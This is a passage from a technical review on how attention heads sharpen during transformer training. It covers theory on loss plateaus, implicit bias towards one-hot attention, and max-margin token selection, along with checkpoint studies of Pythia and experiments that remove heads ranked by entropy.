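The theory assumes a very wide network and strong regularisation. It uses a squared-error loss, random tokens and no causal mask, and the training data supplies the correct output at every position. A language model has to develop its copying head together with later layers, which could change the type of transition.

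### More data is not the same as more training

Each point in these results is a separate network at the end of training. A network trained on 800 sequences does not have to pass through the patterns that are best for 100 or 300 sequences during training. Its weights change in small steps, so its entropy has to pass through intermediate values even if the best pattern jumps as the dataset grows. A direct test of the theory would plot final entropy against the number of training sequences, with a separately trained network for each point.

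Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no advance warning. Their conclusion concerns increasing the amount of data, so progress may still be visible within one training run. Gopalani and Hu saw such progress while the loss was still flat. They used 256 new sequences at every step, so their model had seen more than 300 sequences after two steps, yet the plateau lasted for more than 100 steps. Their model used linear attention, and its loss still dropped suddenly. The tasks differ, so the thresholds do not carry over, but sudden learning over time evidently does not require the first-order transition that softmax produces in the copying task.

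### Why longer sequences lengthen the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues derived the length of the plateau from a model in which training time is the variable. The model's input is T random vectors of dimension d, and the target is a fixed matrix W* times the last vector. The model averages the vectors with softmax weights and multiplies the result by a learned matrix W. It learns one logit for each position directly, so it doesn't compare queries with keys.

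Two numbers describe its training. The first, w, measures how far W has moved towards W* and equals √d when the two match. The second, Δ, is the gap between the last vector's logit and those of the others. Both start at zero, so the last vector starts with an attention weight of 1/T.

While Δ is small, this weight is about (1 + Δ)/T. For large T and d, and infinitely small training steps, the early equations are

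dw/dt = (1 + Δ)/(T√d)

dΔ/dt = w/(T√d)

At the start, more attention to the last vector would not help, because the output weights cannot use it yet. The output weights therefore have to grow first, and they learn slowly because only 1/T of the attention carries a useful signal. Once they have grown, the logit gap starts to grow too, which strengthens the signal for the output weights. This feedback eventually produces the sudden drop in loss.

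The solution is w = sinh(τ) and Δ = cosh(τ) − 1, with τ = t/(T√d). Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the time needed to reach the same w and Δ. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is approximately

(T√d / 2) ln(2εT√d)

In simulations of the full model, the plateau grew as T^0.99 d^0.49, which is very close to T√d.

The equations also show that an entropy curve would reveal little of this early progress. For small Δ, the entropy is about ln T − Δ²/(2T), and Δ grows as τ²/2, so the fall in entropy grows with the fourth power of time. With T = 512 and τ = 1, the relevant vector's weight has risen by roughly 70%, while the entropy has fallen by only about 0.0004 nats from 6.24. The curve looks flat and then drops suddenly, although the equations are smooth.

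Zucchet and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with Adam on a version of the task where the relevant position varied and a marker identified it. The plateau grew as T^0.80 d^1.29, so doubling the sequence length T made the plateau about 1.7 times as long. The optimiser changed both the plateau's length and the exponents. In a one-layer, one-head transformer, the exponent for T was 1.07 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam. Adam was up to almost a hundred times faster on hard versions of the task.

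The exponent for T also depended on the task. In a separate comparison, it was 0.58 when the relevant position varied and about 0.3 when it was fixed, so longer sequences slowed learning less when the model could select by position. The toy model explains why longer sequences slow learning but does not give the right exponents for transformers.

### How repetition shortens the plateau

If the relevant vector appears B times in a sequence of length T, uniform attention gives it B/T of the weight instead of 1/T. The predicted plateau is then B times shorter, apart from a slowly changing logarithm. The plateau length scaled as B^−0.99 in the simulations and B^−0.80 in the two-layer transformers. In the toy model, the head ends up attending evenly to all B copies, so its ideal entropy is ln B rather than zero.

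The same vector can also recur across training sequences. Suppose that it fills the relevant position with probability q, and that a new random vector appears there otherwise. The plateau then scales as

T√d / √(q²d + (1 − q)²)

With d = 64 and q = 0.5, this makes it about a quarter as long. The output weights quickly learn to handle the repeated vector, and training then pushes the head to attend to the right position. The increased attention speeds up learning for the other vectors. The advantage is temporary, because the uneven data slows the later stages of training.

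Zucchet and colleagues found similar benefits in their recall task, where the model must find a given token's partner. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, even when the test data had no repetition. Too much repetition, however, led to solutions that did not generalise. If the queried token appears several times, for example, a model can often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent partner without matching the query to anything.

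### From single tokens to pairs

The recall task needs an induction circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the circuit's training to three numbers: the strength of the output weights, of content matching in the second layer, and of the link from each label to its item in the first layer. They proved that, for N item-label pairs, these strengths develop in the order listed.

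The output weights take time proportional to N to learn, because the correct label makes up about 1/N of an even average. The matching layer takes time proportional to N², because it also depends on the faint information that untrained attention passes from each item to its label. Once these two parts are in place, the first layer receives a strong signal and learns quickly, so the whole circuit takes time proportional to N². The exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured in transformers.

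The proof assumes that all three numbers start at zero, that training takes infinitely small steps and that the input vectors are orthogonal. The timing results also assume that only these three numbers are trained. In experiments, a simplified transformer with all its weights trainable learned in almost the same way. Lavie and colleagues point out that such timescales cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, since both can follow a precise scaling law.

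*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) had already shown these stages of learning in small transformers trained on sequences that each came from a different Markov chain. The models had to estimate each chain's transition probabilities from the sequence itself. During training, they first predicted every symbol with equal probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, and finally counted which symbols had followed the current one. One-layer models never reached the last stage.

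A model can count single symbols with uniform attention, so the first drop in loss does not require attention entropy to fall. The second drop came as the two layers formed an induction circuit that attends to every earlier match. Lavie and colleagues found a similar sequence for linear attention, but Edelman and colleagues observed these stages over training time in softmax transformers.

The intermediate solution seems to delay the final one. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-symbol frequencies were useless, the models learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. To explain the stages, they proved that a simplified model without softmax can find the solution based on pairs in two gradient steps. The proof requires carefully chosen learning rates and a switch to especially informative Markov chains for the second step,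 so it does not predict how long the plateau lasts in ordinary training.

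## Theory: how optimisation sharpens attention without need

In the copying task of Lavie and colleagues and the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, attention sharpens because attending to the right position improves predictions. But gradient descent can also push a head towards a single position when broader attention would predict just as well. The low entropy then comes from the training process rather than the data.

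### Many attention patterns, one prediction

The value-softmax model isolates this effect. It has p positions, each with a learned value vector vᵢ and logit aᵢ. Softmax turns the logits into weights sᵢ, and the output is the weighted average Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ. The model has no queries, keys or input, so training adjusts each logit and value directly.

The output should point as far as possible along a fixed direction b of length one. Write uᵢ for the dot product of b and vᵢ. The model's score is then

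z = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢ

and its logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)), which falls towards zero as the score grows.

Sharp attention is not necessary for a low loss. With three positions, the score is 5 if every uᵢ is 5 and the weights are even, or if only one uᵢ is 5 and that position has all the weight. In 2026, researchers analysed which of these solutions training reaches.

### How a small lead grows

The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −γ, where γ = 1/(1 + exp(z)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the minus signs cancel and every parameter moves in the direction that raises z. With very small steps, this gives

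duᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ

daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − z)

A logit rises if its position does better than the weighted mean, here z, and falls if it does worse, as in the equations of Yüksel and colleagues. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives a similar rule, in which attention moves towards values that are better than a baseline. The first equation makes the process self-reinforcing, because a position with more weight also improves its value faster.

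For example, if s = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and u = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the mean z is 0.2 and γ is 0.45. All three values grow at the same rate, 0.15. The logits change at rates of 0.015, 0 and −0.015. After a step of size 1, the weights are about 0.338, 0.333 and 0.328. The first position's value now grows faster than the others, which widens its lead in the next step.

Solving the equations numerically from this start gives approximately the following course:

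| Time | Weight on the leader | Probability of the correct answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.39 |
| About a million | 0.99 | Almost 1 | 0.06 |

Most of the fall in entropy comes after the model has almost stopped making errors. At time 40, the prediction is already good, but the entropy is still 94% of its maximum.

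The researchers proved that this happens whenever attention starts even and the uᵢ all differ. The order of the positions never changes, the gaps between their values keep growing, the loss goes to zero and the weights approach a one-hot pattern. The weight concentrates on the position with the largest uᵢ at the start, however small its lead.

The proof guarantees only slow sharpening. Let Γ(t) be the total of γ up to time t, and δ the smallest initial gap between two values. The weight of any other position, divided by the leader's, is at most

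1 / (1 + δΓ(t)/p)

and Γ(t) grows only like log t. In the example, δ is 0.1 and p is 3, so Γ must reach 270 before the bound guarantees a ratio below 0.1. No training run lasts that long. The ratio actually falls below 0.1 before time 500, so the bound is loose. A finer estimate in the same analysis has the other weights shrinking at least as fast as 1/(log t)², which is still slow.

### Squared loss and sigmoid attention

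With squared loss, the model has to match b exactly, and γ becomes 1 − z. If the value vectors start along b, the equations are otherwise unchanged. The model therefore follows the same path as under logistic loss but stops where z reaches 1. In the example, the leader's weight is only about 0.36 at that point, and the entropy has fallen from 1.099 to 1.096 nats.

The difference depends on how quickly the error disappears. Under logistic loss, γ shrinks slowly enough for its total to grow without limit. Under squared loss, it shrinks exponentially, so its total stays finite and attention sharpens only partially. Slower learning should therefore produce sharper attention, and the researchers confirmed this by making a regression problem harder to optimise.

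A third loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution, also produced weaker sharpening than logistic loss. If a rule determines the next symbol, the target is a single symbol and the model can keep increasing its confidence. In a random Markov chain, the target is a spread of probabilities that the model can match with finite scores, so the push towards one-hot attention should be weaker. However, the experiments with this loss used only the value-softmax model.

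The bias towards sharpness can determine which of several equal-loss solutions training reaches, but it need not override the data. The heads that Yüksel and colleagues trained kept the rule's unequal proportions, where sharper attention would have made the predictions worse. In the value-softmax model, sharper attention does not increase the loss.

Sigmoid attention removes the competition between positions. It applies the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) to each logit separately and does not make the weights sum to one. The logits then change at the rate

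daᵢ/dt = γ σ(aᵢ)(1 − σ(aᵢ)) uᵢ

Sigmoid attention does not subtract the mean, so all three logits in the example would rise, because all three values are positive. The researchers did not see the same sharpening with sigmoid attention under logistic or squared loss.

The effect can occur without exponentials. Dividing squared logits by their sum also led to one-hot weights under logistic loss, while dividing the logits themselves by their sum did not sharpen attention enough.

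### Tests in transformers

The researchers tested the prediction in a small transformer, using a classification task in which every token reveals the label. They divided the vocabulary into four groups and drew all the tokens of a sequence from one group, which the model had to name. The model could therefore solve the task with uniform attention, one-hot attention or anything in between.

They then took two sequences with different labels and replaced the most-attended token in one with the most-attended token in the other. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this could easily switch the prediction to the other label, even though every remaining token still indicated the original one. The model had learned to rely on one token when it didn't need to. The swap is stronger evidence of this than an attention map, because it shows the effect on the output. Swapping the token had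 less effect as the researchers added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, trained with the same hyperparameters and compute. They ran both on 1,000 samples of ordinary text, each up to 256 tokens long, and measured the share of each head's total weight that went to its top token. The softmax model's heads were considerably sharper.

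Both models come from *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), which reports the same training loss for each. The sigmoid model averaged 59.6% across a set of benchmarks and the softmax model 59.0%, so the sharper model had no advantage. The results for smaller models are less clear-cut. With 1 billion parameters and inputs of about 4,000 tokens, the sigmoid model averaged 48.2% and the softmax model 49.2%.

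The comparison supports the claim that softmax itself makes attention sharper, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the competition in the equations above. The top token may also be an attention sink, which the theory predicts when many positions need the same output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in models with unnormalised sigmoid attention.

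### Growing weights

An older explanation starts from the size of the weights. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps, while the direction of the parameter vector changed less and less.

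Attention sharpens whatever the task if the query and key matrices grow while their directions stay fixed. Each logit contains the product of the two matrices, so doubling both quadruples the logit if the head's input stays the same. If both matrices grow in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to t. Merrill and colleagues proved that a network whose parameters all grow without limit at the same rate approaches a saturated network, which is the limit of multiplying every parameter by an ever larger constant.

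Saturated attention puts all its weight on the position with the highest logit, or divides it evenly among positions tied for the highest, so it is not always one-hot. Logits of 2, 2 and 1 give saturated weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a head's logits are all equal, its attention stays uniform however large the model's parameters become.

To measure saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied the parameters of trained models by 1,000 and compared the internal vectors before and after. In the last layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Small language models trained on two text collections reached 1.00. In the small models trained on newspaper text, saturation pushed most heads towards one of the two extremes of entropy. After scaling, these heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average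 for even attention over all visible tokens.

Theorists also use this limit to study which formal languages transformers can recognise. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) uses the same tie-averaging attention and notes that softmax can approximate it at a fixed sequence length, but that the approximation fails for longer strings.

Whether real training gets close to the limit depends on what stops the growth. Merrill and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that weights kept growing under ordinary amounts of weight decay, but warned that other settings might change this. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a documented training run of a language model, the query and key matrices stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens, when weight decay began to outweigh the gradients. Some newer models also normalise their queries and keys. With this normalisation, the largest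 attention logit in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) levelled off during training.

Low entropy requires large differences between logits, so a limit on the logits also limits how sharp attention can be. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that slower learning of the queries and keys in upper layers therefore delays when low-entropy attention can first form there.

Timing is also a problem for explanations that rely on slow, continuing weight growth. *$S^3$* (2026) measured checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on fixed text and found that the whole fall in attention entropy came in about the first 2% of training steps. Weight growth could still sharpen individual heads later, but in this model it did not lower overall entropy any further.

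### Selecting a token by the largest margin

Growing weights explain why a head's preference sharpens, but not which token it prefers. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies that choice in a model that classifies sequences into two classes, using one trainable query p and a fixed output vector v. A token's score is how much it would contribute towards the correct label if it received all the attention. The model's output is the average of these scores, weighted by attention.

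With the output vector fixed, the best possible pattern puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. Softmax can approach this pattern but never reach it, so a larger p can always lower the loss. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that p grows without limit if all the other tokens in a sequence have equal scores.

The direction in which p grows resembles the solution of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. Here the groups are the selected tokens and the rest. The direction comes from the shortest p that satisfies

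p · (k_selected − k_other) ≥ 1

for every other token in every training sequence, where k is a token's key. If p is R times this solution, the selected token's logit is at least R above all others. With 64 tokens and R = 8, its weight is at least 0.98.

Gradient descent can settle on a token that is not the best one but scores higher than its neighbours, the tokens whose logits come closest to its own in the support vector solution. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved convergence to such a solution when training starts close enough to it. From an arbitrary start, they proved convergence to the best token only for a single training sequence, again assuming equal scores for the other tokens.

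This result differs from the value-softmax theorem because the output vector is fixed. The model cannot improve its values instead, so sharp attention lowers the loss. Tarzanagh and colleagues also considered learning the output vector and the attention together, but for that case they analysed the best solution under each limit on parameter size and then relaxed the limit. This method often indicates where gradient descent ends up, but it does not describe how training gets there.

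*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to start near the solution. In its model, the token embeddings take one gradient step and then stay fixed while the query trains to convergence. Each sequence contains exactly one token that identifies its label, and all the others are equally common in both classes. If the query settles on a direction, that direction selects every informative token, with the largest margin possible for the set of tokens it selects. It may also select some uninformative tokens that tie with the informative one, unless the data meets a further condition. The output vector stays fixed throughout, so the result does not cover the joint training of attention and output either.

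### When the values learn faster than the attention

How sharp attention becomes in a finite time depends on how quickly the query-key and output-value circuits learn. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained one-layer models on sequences that mix uninformative tokens with informative ones, which occur in only one class. They varied r, the learning rate of the query-key circuit divided by that of the output-value circuit.

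Under simplifying assumptions, each circuit's training can be described by one number, its strength. The strength of the output-value circuit grows like log t, and that of the query-key circuit like r(log t)², until attention nears its limit. In simulations, the loss went to zero for every r. Nearly all the attention went to informative tokens when r = 100, but attention stayed close to uniform when r = 0.01. Low loss therefore does not imply low entropy, even when some tokens are uninformative.

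Vashisht and Ramaswamy explained the difference by holding attention fixed while the output-value circuit trained. In the standard version, where that circuit is a product of two matrices, the loss nearly reached zero with only 20% of the attention on informative tokens. At 40%, sharpening the attention further soon stopped helping. If the output-value circuit learns quickly, it removes the error that would otherwise have driven attention to sharpen.

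In their theory, all informative tokens in a sequence keep the same weight because nothing in the starting point or the data distinguishes them, so attention does not become one-hot. With five informative positions, the entropy tends to ln 5, or 1.61 nats. In the value-softmax model, small initial differences break such ties, and attention concentrates on one position.

The learning rates had a similar effect on three language tasks. Vashisht and Ramaswamy multiplied the query-key learning rate by 20 to 100 and counted how often a large part of the attention fell on tokens that people had marked as relevant:

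| Task | Test score, usual rate | Test score, faster query-key learning | Cases with focused attention, usual rate | Cases with focused attention, faster query-key learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.65% | 42.95% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.67% | 76.85% |
| Detecting hate speech (HateXplain) | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0% | 43.5% |

Test scores rose by about one point at most, although attention changed a great deal. With faster query-key learning, removing the tokens that attention ranked as important lowered the predicted answer's probability more, so the sharper patterns reflected somewhat better which tokens the model used. But the measure counts attention on relevant tokens, not entropy, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over ten relevant tokens would score as well as a head that puts it all on one of them.

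### Assumptions behind the one-hot limit

The value-softmax theorem treats each logit as a free parameter. In a transformer, the same query and key matrices produce the logits for every sequence, so sharpening attention in one sequence can worsen it in another. The theorem also requires the error to point along a single direction throughout training. Some of the regression experiments violated this condition and still produced sharper attention, but the proof does not cover them.

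The theorem does not include weight decay, which could make attention either sharper or more even. To reach a score of 5 with even attention over three positions, the three uᵢ must average 5, so their squares add up to at least 75. A one-hot head needs only a single value of 5, with a square of 25. Decay on the values therefore favours sharp attention, while decay on the queries and keys favours small logits and thus even attention. Which effect is stronger will depend on the model.

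The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, whereas most language models train with Adam or similar optimisers. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so training slows less as the error shrinks, and the logarithmic timescale may not apply. The optimiser can also change which solution training approaches. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Adam and Muon maximise different margins from gradient descent for a class of networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Softmax attention does not belong to that class, so how these optimisers affect the choice of token remains an open question.

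## Language models observed during pretraining

Researchers can follow attention heads through training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved along the way, even though ordinary text has no known rule for which tokens matter. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints for each training run.

### Capabilities that appear at random times

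Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size, they compared ten training runs with different random initialisations. Each run lasts 143,000 steps, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps after the first thousand.

They tested one prompt at a time. In the copying task, the prompt is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. They counted the capability as first present at the earliest checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

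All ten runs learned the task at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, although runs of the same size learned at very different times. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump took at most 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of training, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it was faster.

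These random times seem to conflict with *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads emerge, and that the timing varied little across three random seeds. Perhaps a head forms on a regular schedule, but the model starts to use it on a particular prompt at a less predictable time. Baherwani and colleagues found that emergence times differed even between prompts for the same copying task. They speculate that one circuit does the copying and another controls when it is applied. In their simplest repetition task, where the model completes "atten" with "tion" when the whole word has appeared earlier, even small models succeeded early in training.

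The location of induction heads is much less predictable. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three models trained from scratch with different seeds had induction heads at 12 of 144 possible places, with no overlap between the models. Averaging entropy at a given place across seeds would therefore mix induction heads with other heads.

### Pasting later attention into an earlier checkpoint

To test whether changes in attention cause the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that solved a prompt and the checkpoint just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded every head's attention weights. Then, in the earlier model, they replaced one head's attention weights S with the later weights S′ and kept its value vectors V, so the head computed S′V instead of SV.

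They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then patched the highest-ranked heads together, up to 16 at a time. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more of it. One reason is that copying requires both heads of an induction circuit, so patching only one leaves out a step.

The earlier model could evidently use the right tokens as soon as its heads attended to them. This fits the theory of Zucchet and colleagues, in which the output weights develop before attention sharpens. However, the earlier checkpoint was at most 1,000 steps behind, so the experiment does not show how long the model had been able to use those tokens.

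When heads are selected on the same prompt that is used to measure the recovery, the selection favours heads that look important by chance. The overlap between prompts is some evidence that chance does not explain the whole selection. In Pythia 410M, two copying prompts shared on average 6 of their 16 highest-ranked heads, while random selection would give about 1.5. However, the overlap ranged from 10 heads in one training run to 2 in another, which is barely above chance.

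Many of the highest-ranked heads, especially at early checkpoints, were attention sinks. Baherwani and colleagues first considered excluding heads in which every token gives its largest weight to the first token, but this rule missed heads that were still turning into sinks. So they discarded any head in which every later token in the prompt increased its weight on the first token between the two checkpoints.

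The chance levels that Baherwani and colleagues report imply that the filter left only about 120 to 270 of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M, depending on the run. Many heads were thus shifting their attention towards the first token just as the model learned to copy. A fall in average entropy at that time could come from these heads as well as from the heads that copy.

An important change in attention can also leave entropy unchanged. In another task, a sentence mentions John and Mary and says that John gave something away, and the model must name the recipient. Before the model could do this, one head gave "John" considerable weight at the final position. Afterwards, it gave most of the weight to "Mary". If the head had only swapped its weights on the two names, its entropy would have stayed the same.

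Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Attention may be less of a bottleneck for more complex capabilities.

### Following individual heads

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected a head in the finished Pythia 160M and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. It recorded how much attention the head gave to the second mention of a repeated item, together with a projection that measures what the head writes:

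| Training step | Attention to the second mention | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head learned to attend to its target between steps 2,000 and 3,000. After that, its attention weight rose by only a tenth, but the projection more than quadrupled in size. A similar head in Pythia 410M became less focused, with its weight on the target falling from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end, while its projection grew more than eightfold. An entropy curve would show roughly when these heads learned to attend to their targets, but not the later growth of their output.

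A head can also start to specialise without first learning a pattern common to all heads. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia 14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The induction score rose only in the heads that became induction heads. In the Markov-chain experiments of Yüksel and colleagues, by contrast, all heads learned the most important pattern before some of them moved away from it.

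Some heads that seem to select by position also respond to content. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads in Pythia 14M and 410M that attend to the previous word. One head in Pythia 14M developed this pattern at around step 2,000. Some of these heads, including 11 in Pythia 410M, attended more strongly to words that settle an ambiguous word's meaning than their general preference for the previous word would explain.

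Heads that look specialised at one checkpoint may also change roles later in training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) classified heads by how they contribute to answering factual questions. The number of active general-purpose heads rose from 94 to 233, and the number devoted to specific answers from 11 to 99. The answer-specific heads changed often. Between the final model and the checkpoint just before it, their overlap was only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets.

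### Entropy curves over pretraining

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked attention entropy in a model they trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. The model had about 573 million parameters and 16 layers, with 16 heads per layer. For each head, they computed the normalised entropy of the final token's attention weights, which is 1 when attention is spread evenly.

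Entropy fell in all layers early in training, but the order of the layers by average entropy hardly changed. The first layer was unusual because the entropy of all its heads stayed close to 1 throughout training. These heads kept averaging over nearly the whole input, so a model can learn without every head concentrating on a few tokens.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much entropy varied between the heads in each layer. This variance rose quickly and then declined in deep layers, but rose steadily in shallow ones. They interpret it as a measure of how much the heads' functions differ, and conclude that deep layers specialise before shallow ones.

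The curves support only the narrower conclusion that differences in sharpness appear earlier in deep layers, because heads can differ in function without differing in sharpness. In the Markov-chain task of Yüksel and colleagues, for example, the ideal heads have different roles but equal entropies, so the variance between their entropies is zero. The later decline in variance in deep layers is also hard to interpret, since the heads may have become more alike in function or only in sharpness.

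Another measure gives a different order. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared the heads of Pythia 1.4B with the attention features that its theory predicts from the leading terms of the gradient. Of the three layers it examined, heads diverged from one another faster in the middle one, layer 13, than in layers 2 and 24. The studies used different models and measures, so the order in which layers specialise is not established.

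Some heads keep sharpening long after the early fall in entropy. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) reports heads in Pythia models whose logits kept growing late in training, roughly in proportion to the cube root of training time.

They derived this rate for a softmax that has to learn a very sharp distribution. Let β be the standard deviation of the logits:

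1. Once the softmax ranks the options correctly, most of the remaining error comes from inputs where the two highest logits are nearly equal.
2. As β grows, the gaps between logits widen, and the share of inputs that are still close calls shrinks in proportion to 1/β. The loss L shrinks at the same rate.
3. Gradient descent raises β at a rate proportional to −dL/dβ, which is proportional to 1/β².
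4. Solving this equation gives β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far.

Doubling the logits therefore takes eight times as much training. The T5 measurements of Merrill and colleagues would suggest much faster growth, in proportion to t.

With a constant learning rate, a head that follows this law would still double its logits over the last seven eighths of training, which should noticeably lower its entropy. An average over all heads could hide this drop if only a minority follow the law, or if others become more diffuse at the same time. Plotting each Pythia head's entropy against training steps would show which heads are still sharpening.

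### Removing heads ranked by entropy

Chen and colleagues tested whether sharp or diffuse heads matter more in Qwen3-0.6B, a trained language model with 448 heads. They measured the heads' normalised entropy on 11 tasks and selected four heads whose entropy stayed above 0.5 on every task and three whose entropy stayed below 0.06 on every task. On school mathematics problems, which average 78 tokens, these limits correspond to about 9 and 1.3 effective tokens. They then removed each group and, for comparison, four random sets of three or four heads.

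| Test | Intact model | High-entropy heads removed | Low-entropy heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| Questions about long stories (NarrativeQA) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2–14.5 |
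| Finding a planted fact (NIAH) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

Removing the high-entropy heads cut the two mathematics scores by about 80%, but removing the low-entropy heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that high-entropy heads gather information from across the text, while low-entropy heads mostly act as attention sinks or attend to nearby tokens.

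The comparison confounds entropy with depth. Three of the four high-entropy heads are in the first layer and the fourth is in the second, so removing them alters the input to nearly the whole model. The random sets match the groups in the number of heads and layers, but not in which layers they use, and none has more than one first-layer head. One random set includes the high-entropy head from the second layer, which Chen and colleagues intended to exclude, and removing that set did little damage to performance on mathematics. The large losses therefore probably depend on the three first-layer heads. Removing three other heads from that layer would show whether the original three heads' high entropy matters.

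Another of their experiments does compare heads within the same layer. They trained versions of their own 573-million-parameter model that apply either the two highest-entropy or the two lowest-entropy heads of one layer a second time. Without this change, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 23.97. Repeating heads in the second layer lowered it by 0.52 for high-entropy heads and 0.47 for low-entropy heads. In the eighth layer, the reductions were 0.49 and 0.47, and in the last layer 0.47 and 0.18. High-entropy heads gave the larger reduction each time, but the difference was small in the second and eighth layers, and each result comes from a single training run. The benefit of using a head twice may also differ from the harm done by removing it.

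### Keeping only the sharpest heads

Sharp heads look much more useful in hybrid models. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) studied three of these, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They combine attention layers with state-space layers, which read the text in order and carry forward a compressed summary instead of looking back at individual tokens.

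Michalak and Abreu kept the k heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of all other heads to zero. They asked the models to retrieve one sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. In Jamba, which has 32 heads per attention layer, retrieval remained nearly perfect with k = 5. With no attention heads, retrieval failed completely in every model, and showing the text and question twice did not help.

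The number of heads needed varied between models and depended on whether removal began while the model was reading the prompt or only when it started to answer. RecurrentGemma-2B could lose most of its heads during the answer before retrieval collapsed, but its accuracy fell immediately to about 20% when heads were also removed during the prompt.

On MMLU, Jamba lost about 42 points without any attention heads but far less with only the five sharpest. Michalak and Abreu give inconsistent figures for the smaller loss, reporting a six-point drop in one place and 84% of performance kept in another. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, Jamba did slightly worse with the sharpest heads than with none.

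The paper does not report results for keeping random or high-entropy heads, so the experiment shows that a few heads are enough for retrieval, but not that low entropy makes them useful.

Better evidence for sharpness comes from Michalak and Abreu, who changed the attention weights on the hidden sentence in RecurrentGemma-2B. The intact model retrieved the sentence with 50.3% accuracy. When its heads could attend only to that sentence while answering, accuracy rose to 85.7%. But when every token in the sentence was given the same weight, accuracy fell to 3.7%, the same as when they blocked attention to the sentence. The original weights had a large peak on the token the model had to produce first. The model seems to have needed a sharp pattern within the sentence, not just attention to it, to copy the words in order. Michalak and Abreu caution that they did not follow this peak through the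 rest of the answer and that their way of levelling the weights was crude.

### Why the two removal studies disagree

The tasks explain part of the difference. To repeat a hidden sentence, a model needs one specific token at each step, which suits a sharp head. A mathematics problem may require several numbers and words at once. The Qwen3-0.6B results fit this explanation, since removing the high-entropy heads reduced retrieval by 15% and mathematics by about 80%. Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier pruning method that removed high-entropy heads with little harm, but it was tested only on sentiment classification.

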